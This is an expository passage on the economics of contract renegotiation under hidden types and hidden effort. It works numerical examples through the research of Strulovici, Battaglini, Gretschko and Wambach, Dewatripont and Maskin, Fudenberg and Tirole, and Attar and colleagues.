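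The outcome also depends on any contract the parties already have. Suppose they start with an order for 7 units, which is too small for a low-cost agent and too large for a high-cost one. The principal can let the agent choose between supplying an eighth unit for an extra 2 and supplying only 6 units for 4 less. Each offer just compensates the type it is meant for, and neither type prefers the other's. The principal gains 0.5 whichever type she faces, so she loses nothing in the renegotiation by not knowing the agent's type. An agent earns a rent from renegotiation only if the starting order is too small for both types, as it is when they start with no trade, or too large for both.

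When offers are frequent, the principal proposes nearly efficient contracts at once. Strulovici therefore warns that renegotiation may be easy even when contracts are rarely rewritten.

### How many chances to renegotiate

Strulovici's result requires that no round is known to be the last. If the parties had exactly ten rounds to agree, with almost no risk of interruption, the principal could make no offer in the first nine and propose the full-commitment menu in the tenth. She would then earn 20 in the running example, as she would with a single round. With no fixed limit, she earns close to 19. In the rental model, a last round does not restore full commitment, because the buyer could be using the good in every round, and waiting loses the value of that use.

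Strulovici's mathematics also applies to repeated trade if η is read as the discount rate and the parties carry out the current contract in every round, on the same terms, until they replace it. Maestri studies only equilibria in which the seller's profit is as high as possible after every history and limits the seller to two contracts per round, while Strulovici covers all equilibria and menus of any finite size. Both assume that the agent has only two possible types.

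### Where repeated renegotiation stops

Gretschko and Wambach (2023), in *Stable Contracts under Renegotiation*, ask which contracts the parties would not renegotiate, rather than modelling a sequence of offers. They illustrate the difficulty with an example in which a seller has no costs and a buyer's value for the good is anywhere between 0 and 1. If the buyer refuses a price of 0.5, the seller knows that his value is lower, and a cut to 0.25 seems to benefit both of them. But if he expects her to cut the price to 0.125 after another refusal, he may refuse to pay 0.25 even if the good is worth more than that to him, so the cut to 0.25 may not be an improvement.

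Gretschko and Wambach therefore compare a contract only with alternatives that would themselves last. They describe the state of a negotiation by the current contract and the principal's belief about the agent. A set of states is stable if it meets two conditions:

- From any state outside the set, the principal can offer a menu that leads only to states in the set and leaves neither her nor the agent worse off.
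- From any state in the set, no menu that leads only to other states in the set would make her better off.

A stricter test would reject any contract the parties could improve on, even if the improvement would not last. Renegotiation could then end only in efficient contracts, whereas Gretschko and Wambach's definition allows it to end before reaching them.

With a finite number of types, contracts are stable only if they are efficient and separate the types completely, which extends Strulovici's conclusion beyond two types. With a continuous range of types, the principal does best with contracts that each pool a group of types. Only the least efficient type in each group trades the efficient quantity. This reverses the usual pattern under full commitment, where only the most efficient type overall trades the efficient quantity.

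The reason is that the principal gains less from moving to efficient contracts when the types are closer together. Suppose every agent in the running example currently has the contract for 6 units for 24, which earns the principal 18. To move to efficient orders, she has to pay each type enough that it doesn't choose the contract meant for the next less efficient type. With only the two original types, she pays 28 for 8 units from the agent with a cost of 2 and earns 20. If a cost of 3 is also possible, an agent with that cost delivers 7 units for 27. The agent with a cost of 2 could earn 13 by taking that contract, so she has to pay him 29 for his 8 units and earns only 19.

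| Possible unit costs | Payment for 8 units | Principal's payoff from an agent with a cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 28 | 20 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 29 | 19 |
| 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 | 29.5 | 18.5 |
| Every cost from 2 to 4 | 30 | 18 |

In the last row, the agents keep the entire gain from moving to efficient orders. The principal still earns 18 from every type, so she has no reason to reopen the contract. Her promise to leave it alone is credible even though total surplus could be higher. If there are many types close together, she gains slightly from renegotiating, but even a modest cost of drafting new terms could keep the pools in place.

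For a durable good sold in single units, Gretschko and Wambach's method reproduces the known results. The seller can charge at most the lowest buyer value in the gap case, but can charge the full monopoly price in the no-gap case.

Gretschko and Wambach suggest that stable pools may help explain why employers put different workers in the same pay grade and why buyers sort suppliers into a few categories. Such groups are only weak evidence for the theory, because long-term relationships based on trust or administrative convenience could also produce them.

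The results for finitely many types also assume that the principal's payoff from a given contract doesn't depend on the agent's type. This is true of a buyer who gets 6 units for 24 and gains 18 whatever the units cost to make, but not of an insurer, who loses more on a policy if the customer is a bad risk. Gretschko and Wambach report in *Contract Design with Limited Commitment* that inefficient contracts can survive renegotiation in cases like the insurer's, even with finitely many types. They warn that the choice between discrete and continuous types matters much more when the principal cannot commit, but take no position on which is more realistic.

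## When types change or contracts leave gaps

Renegotiation cannot help a principal who can write a complete contract. It is especially harmful to her if the agent's cost never changes, because what he reveals in one round then matters in every later round. In many real contracts, neither condition holds. A supplier's cost changes with wages and input prices, and no contract can list every event that might make an order too large or too small.

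### Costs that change between rounds

Suppose the agent knows his first-round cost when he signs, but his second-round cost will be drawn independently and is equally likely to be 2 or 4. At signing, he knows no more about the second round than the principal does, so he earns no rent on it. She promises him the efficient orders for that round, which are 8 units for 28 if his cost is low and 6 units for 24 if it is high. He earns 12 in the first case and nothing in the second, so the promise is worth 6 on average, whatever his first-round cost. She therefore pays him 6 less in the first round, offering 8 units for 18 or 4 units for 10. She earns 20 from the first round and 25 from the second, for a total of 45, compared with 40 when the cost never changes.

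The parties have nothing to renegotiate, because the second-round orders are already efficient, but the principal still needs a long-term contract. If she could offer only one round at a time, the agent would know his new cost before she made her second offer, and she would earn only 20 from that round. A high-cost agent must also be able to bear a loss of 6 in the first round.

Most costs can change over time, but an agent's current cost helps predict the next one. Battaglini's *Long-Term Contracting with Markovian Consumers* studies a seller and a buyer who deal with each other indefinitely. The buyer's taste for the good is either high or low, and it changes between rounds in the same way. This is equivalent to the running example with a changing cost, where the buyer is the agent and a high taste corresponds to a low cost.

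Let r be the probability that the agent's cost stays the same from one round to the next, and let q be the second-round order for an agent who claims a high cost in both rounds. A low-cost agent in the second round could take this order, so the contract must leave him 2q. An agent whose cost is high today has a 1 − r chance of earning that rent, and the principal deducts its expected value from his first-round payment. An agent whose cost is low today can pose as high-cost and accept the same deduction, but he has a better chance, r, of earning the rent. He gains (2r − 1) × 2q from the difference, and the principal has to pay him that much more to keep him honest. Weighing this rent against the surplus from a larger order gives

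q = 6 − 2(2r − 1)/r.

The table compares this order with the one the principal would like to set after hearing the first claim of high cost.

| Probability that the cost stays the same (r) | Second-round order under full commitment | Order she would want after the first claim | Principal's payoff under full commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 | 4 | 45 |
| 0.6 | 5.33 | 4.67 | 43.87 |
| 2/3 | 5 | 5 | 43.17 |
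| 0.8 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 41.85 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 40 |

If r is below two thirds, the principal would later like a smaller order than the contract sets. An agent whose cost has fallen would refuse, because a smaller order would reduce his rent. The full-commitment contract is therefore renegotiation-proof, and the agent reports his cost truthfully in each round. If r is above two thirds, the principal would like a larger order and the agent would accept it, so the original problem returns.

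In the terms of the example, Battaglini's general condition requires the chance of a high cost staying high to be at most 1 minus the product of the initial share of low-cost agents and the chance of a low cost staying low. If both costs persist with probability r and 30% of agents start with a low cost, the contract survives for any r up to about 0.77. If only 10% do, it survives up to about 0.91. So the contract can survive highly persistent costs only if low-cost agents are rare enough, and it never survives if the cost is constant.

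Even when the contract fails the test, the principal loses much less from renegotiation if there is a small chance that the agent's cost will change. At r = 0.8, she can write the larger order of 5.5 into the contract from the start and earn 41.65, which is 0.2 less than under full commitment. If the cost is constant, she earns 1 less than under full commitment.

In a longer relationship, the contract becomes more efficient over time. At r = 0.8, an agent who reports a high cost in every round gets orders of 4, 4.5, 4.88, 5.16, 5.37 and 5.53 units in the first six rounds. From the sixth round on, the principal no longer wants to raise his order. Once an agent reports a low cost, all his later orders are efficient, even if his cost goes up again. As in the one-round menu, nobody gains by imitating a low-cost agent. Battaglini shows that the principal could sell her business at no loss to an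 agent who has reported a low cost, but would lose by selling it to one who never has.

As the parties become more patient, the principal's average profit approaches the whole surplus, whether or not they can renegotiate. Nearly all of the relationship's value then lies in the distant future, which the agent can predict only slightly better than the principal can.

### Pooling and persistence

When the full-commitment contract is not renegotiation-proof, the principal may again want some low-cost agents to hide their type. Battaglini (2007), in *Optimality and renegotiation in dynamic contracting*, finds that the principal's best menu always separates the types at least partly, and that the distortion caused by renegotiation never falls as types become more persistent. In the working-paper version, Battaglini shows that the amount of pooling never falls either, although the marginal benefit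 of pooling does not always rise with persistence.

In the running example, suppose the second round counts ten times as much as the first and a high-cost agent does not randomise. Under the best contract, no low-cost agents hide at r = 0.7, about 28% hide at r = 0.8, 65% at r = 0.9 and 95% when the cost is constant. At r = 0.8, the principal would never want more than half of them to hide, however long the second round was, because with half hiding she would already be suspicious enough to keep the second-round order as low as she wanted at signing.

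### Agents who want insurance

A risk-averse agent wants a steady income as well as a high one, which gives the parties another reason to rewrite a contract. In *Flexible Renegotiation and Persistent Private Information*, Strulovici (2012) concludes that renegotiation-proof contracts separate the types if the agent is risk-averse enough or if his type is not very persistent. In *Contract Negotiation and Screening with Persistent Information*, Strulovici (2017) proves a similar result for a principal who supports an agent over several rounds at the lowest possible cost, when only the agent knows whether his need for money is high or low in each round.

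Suppose a contract lasts two years and the agent's need in each year is 1 or 3. His benefit each year is his need times the logarithm of the money he receives, and his need stays the same with probability 3/4. If his need is low this year, he expects it to rise, so the best way to divide 100 is 40 now and 60 later. If his need is high, the best division is about 55 now and 45 later. The principal could therefore replace a contract that gives both types 50 each year with a menu that leaves each type just as well off and costs her about 98 for the low-need type and 99.6 for the high-need type.

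No single contract can be efficient for both types, so the principal can always gain by offering a choice instead of a pooling contract. Strulovici calls this the "separating power of renegotiation". In the two-round model with a constant cost, by contrast, the principal learned more slowly because she had to stay uncertain to keep her promises. The 2017 proof covers two types, a finite number of rounds and a particular family of utility functions.

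*Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Persistent States* (Strulovici, 2022) considers a risk-averse agent who reports his continuously fluctuating income to a principal who insures him. Underreporting gets him more support now but reduces what the contract promises him in future. The parties compare their current terms with the terms they would have after other events, adjusted for the agent's current income and for what the contract has promised him. The contract is not renegotiation-proof if the adjusted terms would be better for the principal and no worse for the agent.

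The truthful contracts that pass this test differ in only one number, the sensitivity of the agent's promised future benefit to his reports. The best sensitivity is higher when income shocks last longer and lower when the parties are more patient. Persistence may have this effect because a false report about a lasting shock misleads the principal for longer, so the agent needs a stronger reason to be honest. An agent who has misreported, perhaps by mistake, does best to correct the error at once.

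### Learning from bad times

Public events can also change how much the principal can learn about the agent's type, even if his cost is constant and she can offer a contract for only one round at a time. If the environment is constant and both parties are patient, the ratchet effect can prevent her from ever learning his type. In Acharya and Ortner's model, shocks change the value of the work, and both sides observe them before she makes her offer.

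Suppose a job is worth 10 to the principal in good times and 3 in bad times, and the agent's cost of doing it is 2 or 4. In good times she wants both types to work, so she pays 4 and learns nothing about the agent's type. In bad times only a low-cost agent is worth hiring. If he accepts an offer a high-cost agent would refuse, he reveals his type and gives up a rent of 2 in every later good round.

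Whether she can make such an offer depends on how soon good times are likely to return. Suppose the agent expects 0.6 future good rounds, after discounting. His future rent is worth 1.2, so he will reveal his type for a wage of 3.2, which a high-cost agent would refuse. The principal pays 0.2 more than the job is worth, but she recovers 1.2 by paying him only 2 in later good rounds. If he instead expects 1.5 good rounds, he will reveal his type only for at least 5. A high-cost agent would accept that too, so she makes no serious offer and the job goes undone, although it is worth more than it costs a low-cost agent.

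The threshold is one expected good round, so the principal learns only when times are bad and likely to stay bad. With many possible costs, she may rule out a few types in one slump and more in the next. If the shocks keep recurring and she can separate each type from the next in at least one state of the economy, she eventually learns the agent's exact cost and pays him only that amount.

Early luck can also affect the principal's payoff permanently. Suppose business can be slack, normal or booming, and a boom never ends once it starts. If a slack period comes before the boom, a low-cost agent reveals his type and the principal pays him 2 for the rest of the relationship. If the boom comes first, she pays him 4 forever. So two firms with the same prospects and equally able workers can end up with permanently different profits.

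The order of events can matter even if no state lasts forever. Acharya and Ortner give an example in which the agent has one of three possible costs. While the highest cost is still possible, an agent with the middle cost often stays idle to look less efficient, so the lowest-cost agent gains little by imitating him. A deep slump can then persuade the lowest-cost agent to reveal himself. But if a milder slump comes first, the principal may learn only that the agent does not have the highest cost. A middle-cost agent then works more often, which makes imitating him so profitable that the lowest-cost agent never reveals himself, however many slumps follow.

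These results require both parties to see the shocks. If only the principal knew how much the work was worth, she would want to claim that it was worth little, because that is when low-cost agents reveal themselves. Low-cost agents would then have to turn down some of her low offers to deter her from lying. Acharya and Ortner also consider only equilibria that are as good as possible for the principal at every stage, so the agent cannot hold out for a share of the profit once she knows his type.

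### When a contract cannot cover everything

So far, the parties could foresee every possible cost and write terms for it. A contract is incomplete if it leaves out events that affect what the parties should do, because nobody foresaw them or a court could not verify them. Renegotiation can then benefit both sides, since the original contract could not have contained the better terms.

Suppose a buyer orders from a supplier, and both know the supplier's unit cost is 2. With probability 1/2, demand stays strong and q units are worth 10q − q²/2 to the buyer. Otherwise demand falls and they are worth only 4q − q²/2. Both parties will see whether demand falls, but no court can verify it, so the contract has to name a single quantity.

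| Contract | Units if demand is strong | Units if demand is weak | Expected total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 units, never changed | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 units, never changed | 5 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 8 units, changed by agreement | 8 | 2 | 17 |

The best rigid contract is for 5 units, which is too few when demand is strong and too many when it is weak. If the parties can renegotiate, they can contract for 8 units and keep that order when demand is strong. When demand is weak, they cut the order to 2, which turns a loss of 16 into a surplus of 2. The buyer compensates the supplier for the lost sale. They can set the original price so that both expect to do better than under any rigid contract. If a court could verify demand, they could write both quantities into the contract and get the same expected surplus of 17 without renegotiating.

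The parties might try to write a plan for such changes into the contract. Moore and Hart (1988), in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, ask how far a built-in procedure for revising the terms can fill the gaps. They find that the parties' freedom to cancel the contract and negotiate a new one severely limits the form the revisions can take. For example, a clause might make both sides pay a large sum to charity if their reports about demand disagreed. The threat could keep them honest, but if their reports did disagree, both would want to cancel the clause.

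### Investment before renegotiation

Renegotiation can also discourage a party from investing in the relationship. Suppose the supplier in the running example can spend 10 on a machine that lowers his unit cost from 4 to 2. Both parties can see the machine, but a court cannot judge whether it is the right one. The investment is worthwhile because it raises the surplus by 14, from 18 to 32. But if the parties have no contract and later split the surplus equally, the supplier gets only 7 of this gain, so he does not buy the machine. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

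A simple contract can solve this problem, even if the parties are certain to renegotiate. Suppose they agree on 7 units at a fixed price. If the supplier buys the machine, he saves 14 on that order, and the parties then raise the order to 8, which adds 0.5 to the surplus. If he doesn't buy it, they cut the order to 6, which also adds 0.5. He gets the same share of that 0.5 either way, so the machine is worth 14 to him, the full gain in surplus, and he buys it. He can insist on the original order, so that order determines how much of the return on his investment he keeps.

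*Renegotiation Design with Unverifiable Information* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey, 1994) extends this idea to investments by both parties. Its contract sets a default trade and gives one party all the bargaining power in the renegotiation. That party gets every gain beyond the other's default payoff, so it has the right incentive to invest. The other party gets only its default payoff, but the contract can set the default quantity so that this payoff also rewards the right investment. This works only if a court can enforce the default trade and the parties can fix in advance who will make the final offer. It also assumes that each party's investment affects mainly its own cost or value. If the supplier's investment raised the buyer's value instead, a fixed order at a fixed price would not reward the supplier for it.

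Hidden types make the problem harder, because the principal also wants to reduce the agent's rent after he has invested. Evans and Reiche (2014), in *Contract Design and Non-Cooperative Renegotiation*, give an example of a buyer who can spend 0.5 to raise his likely willingness to pay. If the seller designs her menu after he has invested, he expects to gain only 0.42, so he does not invest. She can persuade him to invest by announcing a more generous menu beforehand, with larger quantities for all but the keenest buyers. The least keen buyer who has invested is then offered 2.25 units instead of 1, though the efficient quantity is 4.

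After the buyer has invested, the seller would like to go back to the less generous menu. But the buyer understates his willingness to pay often enough that she offers the generous menu again, so it survives renegotiation in the same way as the planner's menu for a company division. Her announcement of the generous menu therefore works even though she cannot commit to it, but not every menu would survive renegotiation.

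### Contracts that roll over

Some economists dispute an assumption behind incomplete contracts, that parties cannot write enforceable terms based on what they later learn. In *Short-Term, Long-Term, and Continuing Contracts*, Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2015) acknowledge that fully rational parties could do this by using ingenious mechanisms to reveal that information. They instead explain gaps by the cost of arguing. In their account, each party tends to feel entitled to all of any new gain, and whoever is disappointed then performs grudgingly, which wastes a fixed fraction of the amount in dispute.

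They use this idea to explain leases and jobs that usually roll over from one period to the next. Under such a "continuing" contract, neither side has to trade again, but if both do, they treat the old terms as the starting point. Suppose a good is worth 20 to the buyer this year, costs the seller 10 and sells for 15. The table shows how much the parties argue about next year.

| Next year's value and cost | Long-term contract at 15 | New short-term contract | Continuing contract |
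|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 24 and 10 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| 8 and 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, parties who negotiate from scratch can argue for any price between 10 and 24. If they start from the old price, they argue only about who gets the additional 4, so the price ends up between 15 and 19. In the last row, trade is no longer worthwhile, so the parties to a long-term contract have to negotiate their way out of it, while the others can stop trading without negotiating.

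A long-term contract is best if trade will almost certainly remain worthwhile, and a continuing contract is best if business will either carry on much as before or end altogether. However, a continuing contract can break up a good relationship. Suppose that next year the good will be worth 24 to the original buyer, and another buyer offers the seller a profit of 11. The seller would need a price of 21 to stay, and the original buyer would still gain 3. But 21 is outside the range that seems fair given the old terms, so the original buyer may refuse and the seller may leave.

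The evidence for this view of fairness includes telephone surveys from 1986, in which people accepted a price rise that followed higher costs but objected to one that exploited a shortage. The questions were hypothetical, so the answers are weaker evidence about how firms negotiate. People also objected less to price rises when competitors had already raised theirs. If outside offers count as fair arguments, the seller in the example can get her 21 and the relationship continues.

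### Types the principal has not thought of

The principal may also leave a gap because she has not thought of some of the agent's possible costs, so she can't assign them even a low probability. An experienced contractor, for example, may know about costs that never occurred to his client. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure Under Unawareness*, Francetich and Schipper (2025) let the agent tell the principal about additional types before she offers her menu. He does not have to say which type he is, but she may draw conclusions from his decision to speak.

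Suppose the principal in the running example knows the cost could be 2 or 4, but has not thought of 5. She would offer 8 units for 24 or 4 units for 16. An agent with a cost of 5 would lose money on both contracts, so he tells her that such a cost is possible. Agents with lower costs also gain by telling her. If she then considers all three costs equally likely, her best menu is 8 units for 27, 4 units for 19 or 3 units for 15. The two types she already knew about keep the same orders, but each earns 3 more because they can now imitate an even less efficient type.

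With more than three types, an agent may prefer to keep quiet because the principal, after hearing about higher costs, may concentrate on those and no longer offer a contract designed for the agent.

If the principal has overlooked low costs, no agent tells her. Suppose she knows about costs of 4 and 5 but has not thought of 2. An agent with a cost of 2 can take the contract meant for a cost of 4 and keep the difference, so he has no reason to correct her. An agent with a cost of 4 stays silent too, because revealing the lower cost would make him look less efficient. The principal therefore hears about the types her menu would have excluded, but not those she is overpaying. These conversations take place before anyone signs, so they are not renegotiation, though they may make it unnecessary.

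## Ways to keep a contract from being renegotiated

In the running example, a principal who could rule out renegotiation would earn 40 over two equal rounds instead of 39. A clause that forbids changes will not earn her the extra 1. Justice Cardozo wrote in *Beatty v Guggenheim Exploration Co* that such a clause "may be changed like any other," so if the principal and a high-cost agent agree on a larger order, the same agreement cancels the clause.

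Courts sometimes enforce a weaker kind of clause, which limits how the parties may change the contract. New Law Journal describes an English case in which a firm behind on its office fees said that the landlord's credit controller had agreed orally to let it pay later. The contract required changes to be in writing, and as Abbott explains in *Case Comment* (2018), the UK Supreme Court held that this clause invalidated the oral agreement. Cardozo had taken the opposite view, that the parties can waive a ban on oral changes like any other term. According to Unilex's *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018), two widely used international codes contain the same rule the English court applied, but a party can lose the clause's protection if its conduct led the other to rely on an informal change. Such clauses don't help the principal, because she and the agent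 both want the larger order and can agree to it in writing.

The parties could instead promise to pay an outsider a large sum if they ever change the contract. Dewatripont and Maskin point out that the parties could then bribe the outsider to waive the payment. Raising the second-round order from 4 units to 6 creates a gain of 2, and an outsider who will otherwise get nothing should accept part of it. The promise works only if the outsider is known to be incorruptible, and Dewatripont and Maskin suggest that a market for such people might develop.

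### Decisions that nobody can adjust

A contract is safe from renegotiation if the parties cannot physically change what it covers. Suppose the agent must build a production line before the first round that makes the same quantity in both rounds. The principal can offer the full-commitment contract, which lets the agent choose 8 or 4 units per round. Once an agent has built the smaller line, the principal would prefer 6 units, but the line cannot make them, so a low-cost agent gains nothing extra by posing as high-cost. The principal earns the full 40.

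This works because the full-commitment contract orders the same quantity in both rounds. Dewatripont and Maskin warn that rigidity can be harmful if the rounds differ or if the parties learn something new between them. Suppose the agent's second-round cost is a fresh draw, equally likely to be 2 or 4. The principal could earn 45 with flexible orders and would have no renegotiation problem, so a fixed line would give her no useful protection. It would also reduce her earnings by at least 1.75, because the most she can earn with it is 43.25, by ordering 7.5 units per round from an agent whose first cost is low and 5.5 from one whose first cost is high.

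A lender can achieve something similar by being short of money. In Dewatripont and Maskin's example, a project needs a dollar in each period. A good project pays back more than a dollar after one period, while a bad one pays nothing until the second and then returns 1.50. The bad project is not worth starting, but once the first dollar is spent, a second brings in 1.50. A lender with spare funds will therefore refinance it, and entrepreneurs with bad projects will apply. If the first lender has no funds left, the entrepreneur must find another, who knows less about the project and is less likely to lend. However, small lenders also discourage slow but profitable projects.

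### Choosing not to look

Since renegotiation starts from what the principal has learned, she may do better to learn less. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Contractual contingencies and renegotiation*, study an owner who hires a risk-averse manager. The manager can save himself work by first investing in equipment and then hiring staff. How much work this saves depends on conditions that he discovers only after signing and that the owner never sees. He would like her to insure him by paying more when conditions are bad. As in Dewatripont and Maskin's insurance model, the contract deters him from falsely reporting bad conditions by requiring inefficiently little equipment and staff when he reports them.

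If the owner monitors both equipment and staff, she can infer the conditions from the manager's choice of equipment before he hires anyone, and they then renegotiate and remove the limit on staff. If she monitors only staff, she learns nothing about the conditions until it is too late to renegotiate, but the manager is free to choose whatever equipment suits him.

That freedom does little harm if equipment is so expensive that he would buy hardly any under bad conditions. Dewatripont and Maskin prove that when equipment is expensive enough, labor cheap enough and conditions uncertain enough, monitoring only staff achieves the full-commitment outcome and beats every contract that monitors both. Monitoring only equipment never beats monitoring both, because the equipment level is the early signal that leads to renegotiation.

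The owner must also be unable to start monitoring later. Dewatripont and Maskin argue that this is plausible where she must set up monitoring in advance, for example by sending an inspector at the start. She also must not know when the manager has bought his equipment. Once a manager has equipped himself for good conditions, he gains less by claiming that they are bad, so she could then safely offer more staff to any manager who reports bad conditions. Dewatripont and Maskin therefore assume that the manager buys his equipment at a random time known only to him, and that hiring follows soon after.

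### Delay

Renegotiation can also destroy the threats in a contract. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1992), in *Renegotiation-Proof Implementation and Time Preferences*, consider a seller and a buyer who will both know what the good is worth to each of them, although no court will. Suppose the seller must spend 1.2 to produce a good that will be worth nothing to her and either 1 or 2 to the buyer, with equal probability. The buyer can refuse any price above his value. If the price has to be the same in both cases, she can charge at most 1 and always sell, or charge up to 2 and sell only when his value is 2. Either way she expects at most 1, which is less than her cost, so she does not produce the good. A price of 0.9 when his value is 1 and 1.7 when it is 2 would bring her 1.3 on average, enough to cover her cost, and would leave the buyer better off too.

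A contract can make the price depend on the buyer's and seller's values by letting each side challenge the other's claims. For instance, if a seller overstates what the good is worth to her, the buyer can offer a take-it-or-leave-it price below her claim. A seller who lied will accept it, and one who told the truth will refuse. But this relies on the threat that some refusals end in no sale, which both parties would want to renegotiate. Rubinstein and Wolinsky show that if they always renegotiate, only a constant price is possible.

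The model is then changed so that negotiating takes time. If the contract punishes a move with one period's delay and a new agreement takes just as long, the parties cannot avoid the delay by renegotiating. A contract can then again produce any price that lies strictly between the two values and never falls when either value rises. The delay does no harm unless someone triggers it, but the threat does not work if the parties can agree on new terms immediately. The method also requires both sides to know the values, so it does not solve the problem of a principal who is still learning the agent's type.

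### The benchmark for hidden effort

The clearest results on the newest device concern hidden effort, where the danger is that the principal will insure a risk-averse agent after he has worked. Fudenberg and Tirole (1990) prove in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts* that she cannot induce high effort with certainty if she can do this before anyone sees the output.

A numerical example from Attar and colleagues shows why. The agent's benefit from a wage is its square root, high effort reduces his benefit by 2, and he needs a net benefit of 10 to accept the job. Output is 1,300 with probability 3/4 under high effort and 1/4 under low effort, and is otherwise 100. Under full commitment, the principal pays 169 for high output and 81 for low output, which gives the agent benefits of 13 and 9. His expected net benefit is 10 whether his effort is high (12 minus 2) or low, so he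 is just willing to work hard. If he does, the expected wage is 147 and the principal's expected profit is 853.

If the principal is sure that the agent has worked hard, she can replace this contract with a flat wage of 144. He still gets 12, and she saves 3. But if he expects her to do this, he does not work hard, and she pays 144 for an expected output of 400.

Under the best contract that survives renegotiation, only some agents work hard. Those who made little effort can choose a flat wage of 100, while those who worked hard prefer the risky 169 or 81. If the principal makes the second option safer, agents who made little effort want it too, and she has to improve their flat wage. For each extra unit of benefit she gives them, she pays about 20 more to each of them and saves about 3 on each agent who worked hard. If x is the share who work hard, she leaves the contract alone as long as

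3x ≤ 20(1 − x).

So x can be at most 20/23, or about 87%. This limit is a special case of a general formula in Fudenberg and Tirole's working paper (1988). The principal's expected payoff is about 781, which is 72 less than under full commitment, even though renegotiation would have saved her only 3. In some cases she does better by leaving the agent a rent because this allows a larger x, but not here.

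Fudenberg and Tirole suggest that this may explain why companies let executives choose how risky their pay is, for example by converting an earned bonus into stock options. They offer this as a casual impression, and companies could have other reasons for giving executives the choice.

### A private report and a coin toss

In Fudenberg and Tirole's solution, the agent's own random behavior keeps the principal uncertain. Attar and colleagues create the uncertainty in another way, which affects the outcome only if she tries to renegotiate. Their mechanism works as follows:

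1. The parties sign a contract that pays 169 or 81 by default, and the agent chooses his effort.
2. The principal may offer a new contract.
3. The agent privately reports to the mechanism whether she has made an offer.
4. The mechanism tosses a fair coin and shows the result only to the agent. If he reported an offer, a good toss raises his wages to 225 and 121, and a bad toss lowers them to 121 and 49.
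5. The agent accepts or refuses the principal's offer. If he accepts, the new contract replaces the old one and his report stays secret. If he refuses, the old contract applies with its adjusted wages, and the mechanism publishes the report and the toss so that a court can check the payment.

The toss changes the agent's net benefit from 10 to 12 or 8. Suppose the principal offers the flat wage of 144, which is worth 10 to him. He reports the offer, accepts it after a bad toss and refuses it after a good one. His net benefit averages 11, so he gains by reporting. The principal pays 144 after a bad toss and an expected 199 after a good one, or 171.5 on average. She made the offer to save 3, but it raises her expected payment by 24.5.

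| Flat wage the principal offers to a hard-working agent | Agent's response | Her expected wage bill |
|---|---|---|
| No offer | Keeps the default wages | 147 |
| 100 or less | Refuses | 147 |
| Just above 100 | Accepts only after a bad toss | 149.5 |
| 144 | Accepts only after a bad toss | 171.5 |
| Just above 196 | Always accepts | 196 |

No offer that the agent might accept would let the principal pay less than 147, so she makes none. The agent expects this and is willing to work hard, so the principal earns the full 853.

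In this example, the mechanism works only if the toss changes the agent's benefit by more than about 1.22. If the change were 1 instead of 2, the principal could offer a flat wage just above 121 and lower her expected bill to 146.5.

Secrecy matters as much as the size of the lottery. If the principal could see the agent's report, she would make a good offer only to an agent who had reported nothing. If she could see the toss, she could make an offer that was attractive after a good toss and terrible after a bad one. The agent would then do best to keep his default wages and accept after a good toss. Random wages that neither party could see before deciding would not work either, because the agent has to refuse exactly when his refusal is expensive for the principal.

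The principal also cannot avoid the mechanism by demanding an immediate answer. The 2025 paper relies on the legal doctrine of duress, which protects a party's chance to seek advice before signing. In the 2026 version, Attar and colleagues argue more simply that the old contract gives the agent the right to make his report, and the principal cannot take that right away without his consent. The agent also has no reason to report early, since he does better if he sees her offer first.

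An agent who receives no offer gets an average benefit of 10 whether or not he reports receiving one and whether or not he works hard. These ties allow other equilibria. Attar and colleagues break them with tiny penalties for low effort and for false reports, and prove that the full-commitment outcome is then the only equilibrium outcome of the whole game. For a version with no fixed limit on the number of offers, they prove that this outcome is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one.

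All of this assumes that a new contract replaces the old one. The principal might instead offer a side contract that leaves the old one in force. The agent would return 24 after a wage of 169 and receive 64 after a wage of 81, which gives him a flat 145. The side contract would apply only if the old contract paid those default wages. The agent would therefore report that he had received no offer, and both sides would gain, so the original mechanism fails. Attar and colleagues propose a modified mechanism in which the wage after bad output does not depend on the agent's report, which makes it harder to tie a side contract to that report. They say that it works for a standard family of utility functions but omit the formal analysis.

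### Hidden types

The proofs cover only hidden effort. The 2025 paper asserts that the approach also restores full commitment when the agent has hidden costs, but only sketches a mechanism for a two-period procurement model. In the 2026 version, Attar and colleagues say only that they see no particular obstacle to extending the approach to hidden types, and they leave a full analysis to later work.

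In the running example, the agent no longer minds risk, so a lottery over money costs the principal nothing on average. Suppose a high-cost agent has the second-round contract for 4 units for 16, and a coin toss after any report raises or lowers the payment by 3. The principal can offer just over 21 for 6 units. He accepts if the toss lowered his payment, which earns her 21, and refuses if it raised his payment, which earns her 13. She earns 17 on average, compared with 16 if she makes no offer.

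To deter the principal, the lottery must also waste some surplus. Suppose a report cuts the order to 3 units, for which the agent gets 15 after a good toss and 9 after a bad one. The same offer now earns her 21 or 10.5, an average of 15.75. An offer he would always accept must pay more than 27 for 6 units, which leaves her less than 15. She therefore makes no offer. A low-cost agent who had posed as high-cost would not file a false report, because 3 units would bring him an average rent of only 6, compared with 8 from the original 4 units.

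The full-commitment contract then survives, and the principal earns 40. The low-cost agent's rent falls from 20 to 16 and total surplus from 49 to 48, so only the principal gains. The device also works only if the agent cannot quit after a bad toss, when he loses 3, and the parties have only one chance to renegotiate. If they had another, they would also want to enlarge the wasteful 3-unit order. The proof for unlimited offers avoids this problem with a lottery between efficient contracts. The lottery deters the principal only because the agent dislikes risk.

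### Private messages and the Coase result

Private messages can also help a seller who would otherwise be subject to Coasian dynamics. Brzustowski, Georgiadis-Harris and Szentes (2023), in *Smart Contracts and the Coase Conjecture*, study the seller of a durable good who faces a buyer with one of two values. In each period the seller can keep the previous contract or replace it. They find that the seller's profit exceeds the low value by an amount that does not shrink to zero as the parties become more patient, so the Coase conjecture fails. A contract can base later deliveries on the buyer's private report without first revealing that report to the seller.

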